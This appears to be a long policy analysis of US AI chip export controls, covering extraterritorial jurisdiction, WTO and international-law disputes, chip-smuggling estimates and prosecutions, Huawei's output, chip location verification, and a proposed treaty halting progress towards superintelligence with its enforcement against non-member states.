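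Much depends on how direct the threat must be. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says in its November rule that large amounts of computing power could help develop weapons, coordinate cyber-espionage and spread disinformation. That is a good reason to keep chips from a military laboratory, but a weaker reason to keep them from a retailer building a customer-service chatbot. The exemption for recommender systems helps BIS's case a little because it shows some attempt to leave harmless uses alone.

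Secondary sanctions raise a different problem. If Treasury closes a Malaysian bank's New York accounts for lending ringgit to a blacklisted Malaysian data centre, it can say it is only telling American banks whom to serve. Critics can answer that its real purpose is to control a loan between two Malaysian companies. Nagel (2023) argues in *Unilateral Extraterritorial Sanctions* that such sanctions exceed the traditional grounds of jurisdiction. Fining the bank would be harder to defend than closing its accounts, because Treasury would be punishing the loan itself.

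### Does jurisdiction follow the goods?

The United States has long claimed that its export law applies to American goods wherever they are and whoever owns them. Voetelink objects that only persons have a nationality, so a product's origin cannot give a state authority over its foreign owner.

The claim is weaker still for goods that contain no American parts. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay a $300 million penalty for selling hard drives to Huawei. They were ordinary commercial drives, but Seagate had made them abroad with equipment produced using controlled American technology.

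Governments accept some control over resale. Voetelink notes that in 2023 countries needed Germany's permission to send their German-built Leopard tanks to Ukraine. But arms buyers usually promise not to pass weapons on without the seller's consent, so Germany could rely on a promise as well as on the tanks' origin. BIS can obtain a similar promise from Nvidia's direct customer, but a company that buys the chips third-hand has not made one.

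China's suspended controls on foreign goods containing its rare earths rely on the same disputed idea, although Beijing condemns American "long-arm jurisdiction". Customary law can change if enough states follow a practice because they believe it is lawful and others accept it. Voetelink observes that recent extensions of the American product rule drew little international criticism, but does not treat this as proof that they are lawful.

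### The Siberian pipeline dispute

In 1982 the European reaction was much stronger. Western European companies were supplying equipment for a pipeline that would bring Siberian gas to Western Europe. After Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan restricted American sales of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. The following June he extended the restrictions to foreign companies that Americans owned or controlled, and to those that made such equipment with American technical data, such as the French company Alsthom, which made turbine parts under licence from General Electric.

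The European Community, the predecessor of the EU, replied that no accepted ground of jurisdiction supported the measures. It told Washington that "goods and technology do not have any nationality". France ordered Dresser France, a subsidiary of an American company, to deliver its compressors, and Britain forbade several companies to obey the American order. Washington then denied American oil and gas technology to companies that delivered.

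One case reached a Dutch court. According to the legal study service Quimbee, a French company had ordered 2,400 strings of geophones, bound for the Soviet Union, from Sensor Nederland, a Dutch company with an American parent. Geophones detect vibrations in the ground and help engineers find oil and gas. Sensor refused to deliver them because of the embargo.

In *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV*, decided on 17 September 1982, the court in The Hague ordered Sensor to deliver goods bound for the Soviet Union despite an American embargo. The court considered three possible grounds for applying the embargo to Sensor and rejected them all. It rejected nationality because Sensor was incorporated in the Netherlands, and the protective principle because the embargo served American foreign policy rather than countering a threat to American security. It also found that sending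 the goods from the Netherlands to the Soviet Union had no direct harmful effect in the United States.

Reagan lifted the pipeline controls on 13 November 1982, after the allies had reached an agreement on trade with the Soviet Union, but Washington did not concede that the controls were illegal. Voetelink suggests that Washington learned to cite national security explicitly, because citing only a foreign policy aim had given the Europeans a strong legal argument.

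The Dutch court could help the French buyer because it had power over the seller. A Malaysian court could order a data centre in Johor to honour a Chinese customer's lease, but it could not make Nvidia send that data centre any more chips.

### The EU blocking statute

In 1996 Congress passed laws that penalised foreign companies for certain dealings with Cuba, Iran and Libya. The EU responded with a blocking statute, which forbids European companies to comply with the American laws listed in its annex. European courts may not enforce foreign judgments based on those laws, and companies can sue to recover losses the laws cause them. A company can ask the European Commission for permission to comply if disobeying the American laws would seriously damage its interests or the EU's.

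In August 2018, the EU added the restored US sanctions on Iran to the list of foreign laws that its blocking statute forbids EU companies to obey. Large companies, including the French oil company Total, left Iran anyway. EU trade in goods with Iran fell from about €21 billion in 2017 to about €5 billion in 2019. Member states set the penalties for breaking the statute and seldom imposed them, so losing American business was the greater threat to many companies.

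A company could also leave Iran without saying the sanctions were the reason. In November 2018, Telekom Deutschland cancelled the phone and internet contracts of an Iranian bank's German branch. The EU's highest court ruled in 2021 that a company need not normally explain such a cancellation. But if evidence suggests the company was complying with the sanctions, it must prove otherwise. The court also told German judges to weigh the losses Telekom Deutschland might suffer if they made it continue the contracts.

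The annex does not list the American chip controls, so the statute does not protect a European data centre that wants to keep a Chinese customer.

### Why the WTO is unlikely to settle the matter

Export controls must also comply with the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which the World Trade Organization (WTO) administers. Article XI forbids members to ban or restrict exports to one another except through duties, taxes or other charges, and it covers restrictions made through export licences. Requiring a licence that BIS can refuse therefore probably breaks Article XI unless an exception applies.

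The United States relies on the security exception in Article XXI. It lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, but only in certain circumstances. Those relevant to chips are trade that directly or indirectly supplies a military establishment, and "war or other emergency in international relations".

Russia used the WTO's national security exception to defend its limits on the movement of Ukrainian goods across its territory to Kazakhstan and other countries. It argued, with American support, that a WTO panel could not review a state's judgement about its own security. In 2019 the panel in *Russia–Transit* disagreed and held that a panel must decide whether an emergency exists, and that a state must identify its security interests in good faith and adopt measures plausibly connected to them. Russia still won, because the panel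 found that Russia's conflict with Ukraine was an emergency.

The United States would find it easiest to defend controls on chips for China's armed forces. To defend controls on sales to commercial customers, it would have to show that their work indirectly supplies the military or that relations with China amount to an emergency. WTO panels rejected similar American arguments in December 2022, when they ruled against US tariffs on steel and aluminium and a labelling rule for goods from Hong Kong. They found no sufficiently serious emergency in either case.

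China could also question Washington's good faith, since suspending the Affiliates Rule and charging a fee on H200 sales make the controls look partly like economic bargaining tools. But a government may sincerely fear a sale and still accept some risk in exchange for something else it needs, such as rare earths for its weapons.

China filed a WTO complaint (DS615) against the chip controls in December 2022. It said the controls broke Article XI and the rule against discriminating between trading partners, among other provisions. The United States replied that the WTO was not the place to judge national security, and no panel has ruled on the complaint.

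Even if China won a case at the WTO, the ruling would probably not be binding. The losing side can appeal to the Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear new cases since December 2019 because the United States has blocked the appointment of judges. A panel's decision is not binding while an appeal is pending. The United States appealed the steel and Hong Kong decisions, so neither has taken effect.

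A state challenging US economic pressure would also have little hope at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court. The United States withdrew its general consent to the court's jurisdiction in 1985, during a case that Nicaragua had brought against it.

### When pressure becomes unlawful intervention

In the 1986 Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice held that a state may not use coercion to control matters that another state has a right to decide freely, such as its economic system or foreign policy. The court found that the United States had intervened unlawfully by arming rebels against Nicaragua's government. The United States had also stopped economic aid, cut Nicaragua's sugar quota by 90 per cent and imposed a full trade embargo. The court did not consider these measures unlawful intervention, although it found that the embargo violated a treaty between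 the two countries.

A refusal to sell AI chips is milder than a full embargo, so it would be hard to call it unlawful intervention under the Nicaragua judgment. A threat to restrict imports until Malaysia changes its own laws comes closer to unlawful intervention, because it pressures Malaysia's government over a choice that is its own to make. The same objection would apply if a coalition cut off trade with a non-party until that country abandoned a training run that no treaty forbade.

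Many developing states would set a lower threshold for unlawful economic pressure. They point to the UN General Assembly's 1970 declaration on friendly relations, under which no state may use economic measures to coerce another into giving up the exercise of its sovereign rights. Székely (2024), in *Export Restrictions in the Field of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum Computing*, describes a further argument that economic coercion could even count as the "threat or use of force" prohibited by Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, which does not specify armed force. Székely thinks this wider reading is preferable.

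The Charter's drafting history is a strong objection to that reading. At the 1945 conference, Brazil proposed that Article 2(4) should mention economic measures, and the other delegations rejected the proposal. The wider reading could also make conflict more likely, because the target of an embargo might claim a right to respond militarily. Székely notes that Americans discussed this justification for using force to end the 1973 Arab oil embargo. The United States at that time favoured a broad ban on economic coercion, and such a ban would be awkward for its chip controls today.

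Developing states also use their majority in the UN General Assembly to condemn what they call unilateral coercive measures, meaning economic pressure without the Security Council's approval. The Assembly regularly passes resolutions against these measures, with well over 100 votes in favour and about 50 against, mostly from Western countries. The resolutions are not binding, and governments that support them may still adapt to American pressure. For example, Malaysia says it recognises only UN sanctions, but its trade minister told data centres to comply with the November 2026 chip rule.

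### Does American law authorise control of remote access?

BIS also needs authority from Congress. American courts try to read unclear statutes consistently with international law, but Congress can override that law if it does so clearly.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) summarises its powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). BIS may regulate the export, reexport and in-country transfer of "items subject to U.S. jurisdiction". It may also restrict the supply of items for foreign uses that threaten national security or foreign policy, and take other necessary action that the law does not prohibit. The act does not explicitly mention remote access.

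The November rule fits those powers best when a supplier ships new chips, because BIS can treat the planned rental as the chips' end use. The rule also plausibly covers an operator that later takes on a Chinese customer, since BIS's regulations count a change of end use or end user as a transfer.

Applying the rule to older rentals is harder to justify. A data centre in Johor that has served the same Chinese company since 2024 has not moved any chips or changed their use since the rule took effect, but BIS still wants it to get a licence. BIS threatens only to restrict future exports, which suggests it would rely on its clearer power to block the next shipment to the operator.

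The legality of past rentals is also in dispute. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls its new control "a logical extension of existing controls" and says a licence was already required to supply advanced chips "for entities headquartered in" China. If that phrase covers chips that a Malaysian company owns but runs for a Chinese tenant, some earlier deals may have been illegal. In their defence, operators can cite BIS's own opinions from 2009 and 2014, which left remote computing outside its rules.

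An operator could argue that the pending Remote Access Security Act would be unnecessary if BIS already had this power. BIS could reply that the bill would give it broader power, because it would no longer have to identify any movement of chips or change in their use.

A lawsuit would be difficult either way. The 2018 act exempts BIS from most of the ordinary rules for challenging federal agencies in court, so an operator would have to show that BIS had plainly exceeded its powers. A Chinese textile company made this argument, but in 2022 a federal appeals court read BIS's authority broadly and refused to suspend the company's Entity List designation. Since 2024, judges have not had to defer to an agency's interpretation of an unclear law, which may help future challengers.

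## How well have the economic measures worked?

By the end of 2025, smugglers had probably moved several hundred thousand restricted AI chips into China, and Chinese companies were renting many more abroad. Even so, China had only about a tenth of the world's AI computing power. The controls leak heavily, but Chinese developers are still short of chips.

### How many chips got through

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that vendors in China sold 140,000 banned chips in 2024, with a 90 per cent range of 20,000 to 800,000. CNAS multiplied the number of vendors by the number of chips each might sell in a year. Both figures were uncertain. In mid-2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 sellers and the New York Times nearly 100. Many handled a few dozen chips a month, while one described a single order for 2,000.

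Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two estimates of how many chips were smuggled into China. The first starts with the chips that prosecutors and journalists said had left legitimate supply chains in 2024 and 2025, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It assumes that roughly a quarter of smuggling comes to light, a rate based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. That alone would imply more than 1.1 million, but the median estimate is 530,000 after allowing for the possibility that some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. The second estimate, a count of vendors inside China modelled on the CNAS method, is 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

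The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch allows for a detection rate of 10 to 80 per cent. Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, also make up almost 90 per cent of the alleged diversion, and Megaspeed denies smuggling.

The highest figure comes from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, whose data show more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips in China, according to *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026). This is the power the chips draw, so the number of chips depends on the model. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* implies one kilowatt per chip. If an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 1.5 gigawatts would run 1.1 million of them. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200, need about 2 kilowatts each but do the work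 of 2.5 H100s, so the same power would run 750,000 of them, equivalent to 1.9 million H100s.

SemiAnalysis sells the model behind its figure, but Nanos and colleagues also point to public trade statistics. The value of servers that China records arriving from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan records sending to China. Much of that gap arises because Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made. A Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia therefore counts as trade from Taiwan to China only in China's figures. The servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, which suggests they are AI hardware. The customs category also covers ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China, so the statistics are good evidence of a large flow but cannot confirm the 1.5 gigawatts.

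| Estimate | Period | H100-equivalents smuggled | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, as converted by Epoch AI | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Patel and colleagues | To November 2026 | About 1.1 to 1.9 million, converted from 1.5 gigawatts | None given |

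The first three estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk's analyst started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch used the CNAS method for half of its own estimate.

Other evidence shows that the chips are in use, but not how many. C4ADS (2026), a Washington group that traces illicit trade, mapped active routes that included purchases by universities. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found signs of Blackwell chips in Chinese models. That does not prove smuggling, because a Chinese developer could have rented the chips in Malaysia.

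### Megaspeed's missing chips

Megaspeed, the Singapore company that rented chips to Alibaba, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. New York Times reporters found only two employees at Megaspeed's Singapore office, according to Grunewald (2026) in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* Alibaba had reportedly lent Megaspeed money and taken its Malaysian business as collateral.

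The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after its monitoring of chip sales detected suspicious activity. *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026) reports that Singapore opened its own inquiry in February 2025 into possible false declarations about server purchases. In May the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its sales records, and in June Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. That month, American and Singaporean officials jointly inspected Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The US government published this chronology only in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

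In late 2025 Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the US government's request. It found about 86,000 chips but could not find the other 50,000. Nvidia said it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. After visiting more warehouses, Nvidia announced that it had identified "substantially" all the chips, but Grunewald notes that it has not said how many were in those warehouses.

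Singapore's police found too little evidence to charge Huang with an offence over the declarations. They warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role, and they are still investigating the company and six other people. *Banned Nvidia Blackwell AI racks surface in China* (Haslam, 2026) reports banned racks in a Chinese data centre with links to Huang. There is strong evidence that Megaspeed rented chips to Chinese companies, which was generally legal until November 2026, but much weaker evidence that it shipped chips to China.

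### Dummy servers in a rented warehouse

One defendant in the Super Micro case has pleaded guilty. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the American server maker, along with Ting-Wei Sun, a broker, and Ruei-Tsang Chang, who worked in the company's Taiwan office. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, they had a company in Southeast Asia order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States and sent them through Taiwan to the buyer. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China.

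The buyer, which Grunewald identifies as the Bangkok firm OBON, ordered about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025. Grunewald reports that running all the servers would have taken more than 100 megawatts. Thailand's data centres had a few hundred megawatts in total, so anyone who compared the orders with that capacity would have had reason to ask questions.

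Super Micro sent auditors in August 2025. The indictment alleges that they saw thousands of non-working copies of the servers in a warehouse the buyer had rented. Before a later inspection by the Commerce Department, surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and move them onto the copies. Sun also lied to the department's inspector, according to the indictment as described in AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026. Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026).

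Other cases are similar. In *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, Dennis (2026) counts four federal prosecutions since 2025 that involve shell companies and false paperwork. In one, the US Department of Justice accuses three people of trying to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips in California and send them to China through Thailand (*Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*).

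### How far behind China is

By Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power and 3 per cent of the world's. This implies that China had about 2 million of the world's roughly 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 9 per cent. Without the smuggled chips, it would have had about 6 per cent.

Neither figure includes the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report citing the South China Morning Post, puts these at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026. It gives a forecast of 2.8 million by the end of 2027, made before the United States restricted such rentals in November. Grunewald thinks smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of the computing power available to China.

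Satellite images also show the gap. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied images of one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They counted and measured the cooling units on its roofs, worked out how much heat these could remove, and from that estimated how much power the computers inside could use. Combining this with Huawei's chip sales, they estimated the working hardware at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, which the American company SpaceX runs in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much.

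Horinger is nonetheless large enough for a very big training run. At 40 per cent of peak speed, its 81,000 H100-equivalents would perform about 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day and reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 36 days. Huawei's chips may achieve a lower share of their peak, but even at 20 per cent the run would take 72 days. The controls have kept China well behind the United States, but China can still reach every training limit that governments have so far written into law.

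Chinese developers have complained of chip shortages for years. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In November 2025 Tencent said its capital spending was lower than planned because of the supply of AI chips. The next month DeepSeek wrote that its V3.2 model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less computation. These companies have an interest in looser controls, but such statements also reflect poorly on them with investors and customers.

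The gap between Chinese and American models is much smaller than the gap in hardware. In early 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. A developer needs only part of a country's chips for one training run, and can train just as well on chips rented in Malaysia as on chips in China. Techniques also spread quickly through published research, open models and distillation. A chip shortage may hurt developers more after training, when they have to serve millions of users.

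### What the controls can take credit for

Nobody can observe how much computing power China would have without the controls. American technology companies were already spending more on data centres than Chinese companies before the controls began in October 2022, and have spent far more since, so some of the gap in computing power would exist anyway.

Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since Washington agreed in December 2025 to allow their sale. That is about 6 per cent of Epoch's median estimate for chip smuggling. Both American conditions and Beijing's pressure on Chinese companies to avoid foreign chips slowed the sales.

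Prices are better evidence that the controls are limiting supply. Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times what the manufacturer charges. In one case, hardware worth about $50 million sold for $103 million. Chinese buyers would have no reason to pay that much if they could get enough chips lawfully. The markup also reduces how much computing power they can buy with the same money.

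The clearest effect is on Huawei's production. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make the equivalent of about 880,000 H100s in 2026, while Nvidia will make the equivalent of 23 million. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) attributes the difference to Huawei making fewer chips and each chip being less powerful. The Ascend 950, Huawei's best chip of 2026, has about half the performance of an H100 at 8-bit precision.

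Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which BIS has restricted since December 2024. About a third of the 1.5 million chips Huawei is making this year depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, and half use a slower type of memory. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. It is easier in this case to say what would have happened without the controls, because Samsung and SK Hynix already made the memory Huawei needed and had sold it to Chinese customers.

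### Inspectors and prosecutors

BIS is a small agency for this job. Its 2024 budget for controlling all kinds of exports was about $190 million, less than a tenth of what the buyer in the Super Micro case spent on servers. Congress has since raised it to about $235 million. BIS carries out more than a thousand end-use checks a year, in which officials visit a buyer to see whether the goods are where they should be. But when CNAS studied the problem, BIS had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia.

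A site visit proves little if the inspector cannot tell a working server from a copy, or if the owner moves the hardware a week later. Once the chips are in China, investigators can do little about the trade, because selling them there is not a crime. A late discovery can still help them, since one smuggler's records can reveal years of earlier shipments.

Third countries have begun to help. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export American AI chips or ship them through the country, and anyone planning to do so must give the government 30 days' notice. The rule does not cover remote access to the chips.

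Singapore does not enforce American export controls as such, but lying to a supplier about who will use a server can be fraud under its law. In February 2025 prosecutors charged three men on that basis. Epoch AI's list of cases attributes about 15,600 chips, worth $390 million, to two alleged operations there. The chief executive of Aperia, one of Nvidia's first official cloud partners in Southeast Asia, has pleaded not guilty.

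### Chips that report where they are

Location checks using the chips themselves could also replace some of the inspectors' work. The Chip Security Act, which Republicans and Democrats introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location before they are exported. Exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been moved to an unauthorized location.

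One method of checking a chip's location relies on the speed of light. A trusted server in Singapore sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within 2 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 300 kilometres away. Johor is well inside that distance. Beijing is about 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 30 milliseconds. The operator could delay a reply to make the chip seem further away, but could not make it seem closer.

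A dummy server could not respond, and Nvidia could have checked Megaspeed's 136,000 chips without visiting any warehouses. Smugglers could still disconnect a chip, which would then look the same as one in storage, so officials would have to decide how long a chip could go without responding before they visited. Smugglers could also try to extract the key and copy it to a device in Singapore. Chips already in China would be hard to include because their owners would have good reason to refuse the necessary software.

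In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible security risks in its H20 chip, citing American calls for tracking. Nvidia developed optional location software later that year, but it has opposed building remote shut-off switches into its chips. A location check would not reveal what a chip was computing, but honest buyers may still worry about what else the hardware reports.

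### Lost business and new routes

The November 2026 rule quickly affected lawful trade. SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since then, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, and Nanos and colleagues say Dell and Super Micro have told customers there that they cannot deliver existing orders. Some data centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. Some of the delayed projects may resume once operators have licences.

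Earlier changes were also costly. When the Trump administration required a licence for the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and orders it could no longer use.

Smugglers have adapted faster than the data centres have. Morales (2026) reports in *Chinese smugglers turn to Europe as Nvidia ends shipments to Southeast Asia* that the new licence requirements disrupted their usual route, so they began looking for chips in Europe. BIS can extend the requirements to another country, but each extension means more paperwork for lawful buyers and more shipments for the same officials to check. China's chip shortage has meanwhile worsened, so closing a route has an effect, even if it does not last.

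Few third countries can replace Nvidia's chips with Chinese ones. Huawei has shelved its plans to sell AI chips around the world because it cannot meet demand in China (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). Chinese models are easier to adopt because anyone can download the weights that their developers publish. In 2025 Singapore's national AI programme based a new version of its Southeast Asian language model on Alibaba's Qwen instead of Meta's Llama. Patel and colleagues say that many American start-ups also rely on Chinese models. The chip controls did not cause the shift to Chinese models, and could slow it if they leave Chinese developers with less computing power to train the next ones.

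### Do the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued in 2025 that export controls had given Chinese chipmakers the drive and the government support to develop faster. A Chinese company that can buy all the Nvidia chips it wants has little reason to struggle with Huawei's less mature software. Without a reliable supply from Nvidia, it has to make Huawei's chips work, and its engineers' improvements then help Huawei's other customers. Huawei's output rose from 800,000 chips in 2025 to 1.5 million in 2026. Once China can supply itself, the United States will have lost its leverage there, including any it might have used to enforce a common limit on training.

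The main reply is that Huawei already has more customers than it can serve. Extra demand gives it money and a reason to expand, but not the memory and manufacturing equipment it lacks. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Even if smugglers brought in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as China made in 2028, Huawei's output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. Beijing also wanted its own chip industry long before the October 2022 controls, and set up its main national chip fund in 2014.

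The reply is strongest for controls on memory and chip-making equipment, which directly limit what Huawei can make, and weaker for controls on finished chips, which protect Huawei from its main competitor. It also becomes weaker with time, because Chinese memory production is growing and Huawei plans to stack layers of circuits around 2030 to make up for its older manufacturing process.

Patel and colleagues apply the self-sufficiency argument to rented chips. They think Chinese developers who can rent Nvidia hardware abroad are at least slightly less motivated to use domestic chips. The United States can also monitor what these developers do and cut off their access almost at once, neither of which it can easily do inside China. SemiAnalysis thinks the November rule may lead Chinese developers to do more of their training at home and use data centres abroad mainly to run finished models.

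## How would an AI treaty be enforced against countries that stay outside it?

A training limit protects nobody if a country outside the agreement can exceed it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed plan for dealing with such a country in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also published Barnett and Scher's "Off Switch" proposal. Their draft treaty would halt progress towards artificial superintelligence, possibly for decades. They define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

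They think that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. They therefore want the American and Chinese governments to lead a coalition that restricts AI development by its own members and then by everyone else.

### What members would accept

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, and both would have to agree to any new decision. A technical body would do the daily work, and either country could veto its decisions. Other countries could join the council later, presumably only if both founders agreed.

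The table shows the draft's limits on training and how long 16 H100s would take to reach each one. Scher and colleagues assume the chips run at half their peak speed at 8-bit precision.

| Training run | Rule for members | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | Up to a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it in writing | A week to two years |
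| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars | More than two years |
| Over 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Banned | More than ten weeks |

The ban starts at a tenth of the training compute at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Training DeepSeek's V3 would have broken it, as would training 50 to 100 other models that existed by mid-2025. Members could keep using those models.

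The limit is low partly because better methods keep reducing the computation a developer needs. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years and could be trained without approval. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train.

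Members would have 120 days to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into declared sites, where inspectors could check what the chips were doing. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. But it would be far stricter than the American rule on rented computing, which has a threshold of about 760 H100s.

### An embargo, then sanctions

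Suppose Brazil declined to join. Article VI of the draft presumes approval for AI chip sales between members and denial for sales to non-members. Members would therefore stop selling Brazil AI chips and the machines that make them. They would also need the technical body's permission to sell it any other chip made at 28 nanometres or below, a category that includes the processors in most phones and laptops. Brazilian companies could still rent AI chips located in member countries and monitored by inspectors, though Scher and colleagues would consider ending that too.

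If the United States refuses to sell AI chips to a buyer today, the buyer can still try Huawei. Under the draft treaty, China would refuse as well, so a country outside the treaty, such as Brazil, would have no large supplier left. Chinese officials would also start looking for chip smugglers.

Even so, an embargo alone could not keep a country below 10²⁴ FLOP. About 300 H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak could reach that total in 100 days. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smugglers had moved more than 2,000 times that much computing power into China by the end of 2025.

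Chips that a country already owns are a bigger problem. The 35,000 GB300s that the Emirati company G42 may buy have about as much computing power as 80,000 H100s and could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about nine hours. If G42 bought them all and the UAE stayed outside the treaty, an embargo would weaken the country only as its chips aged, which Scher and colleagues expect to take a few years.

The next step is sanctions, along with visa bans and diplomatic pressure. China's membership would matter here too. Iran could use the Bank of Kunlun, and Russia can trade in yuan, because Beijing allows it. If the United States and China both enforced secondary sanctions, a bank in a third country would have almost no way to avoid them.

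### Disruption

If sanctions failed, members could act against the project itself. Article XII states that members may need to take "drastic actions" to stop the development of superintelligence. These "protective actions", as the draft calls them, include cyber operations, seizing chips and military attacks on data centres. Except in an emergency, members should first try lesser measures, including an appeal to the UN Security Council. Any action must be necessary and proportionate, and members may not use it as a pretext to take territory or change a government.

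These safeguards would protect members more than outsiders. Under Article XI, a member that suspects another of cheating can demand an explanation within five days. The council can then order more monitoring, make the accused give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend protective actions. A member can use the same procedure to complain that someone has misused a protective action. A non-party cannot, so if members bombed a Brazilian data centre by mistake, Brazil would have to complain through some other channel.

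Members could act without waiting for the council. Scher and colleagues set short deadlines in the hope that members will wait, but concede that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. Because the council needs consensus, the United States or China could probably block a finding against itself.

The treaty's definitions add to the danger for countries outside it. Under Article II, members must assume that anyone who breaks the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. If Brazil stayed outside the treaty and used 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a flood-forecasting model, members would have to presume it was trying to build superintelligence. As a member, Brazil could have asked for an exception.

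*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) would aim such pressure at far fewer countries. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI. They want states to keep advanced AI from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. Governments would track chips and stop smuggling, protect model weights from theft, and encourage AI companies to detect and block malicious users.

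In that plan, the great powers keep competing but restrain one another by threatening sabotage, an arrangement the three call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The plan needs no treaty or worldwide limit on training, so a country like Brazil has nothing to join or reject. Brazil would have reason to worry only if it made a bid for dominance or its chips reached terrorists. But if Scher and colleagues are right that any developer anywhere could cause a catastrophe by accident, the plan has a serious gap because it leaves most countries alone.

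### Nuclear suppliers and the states that held out

The draft borrows heavily from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970 and has 191 parties. The treaty lets the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep their weapons. The other members promise never to acquire any, and in return they get access to civilian nuclear technology under inspection. Members may not supply nuclear material or specialised equipment to other countries without inspections.

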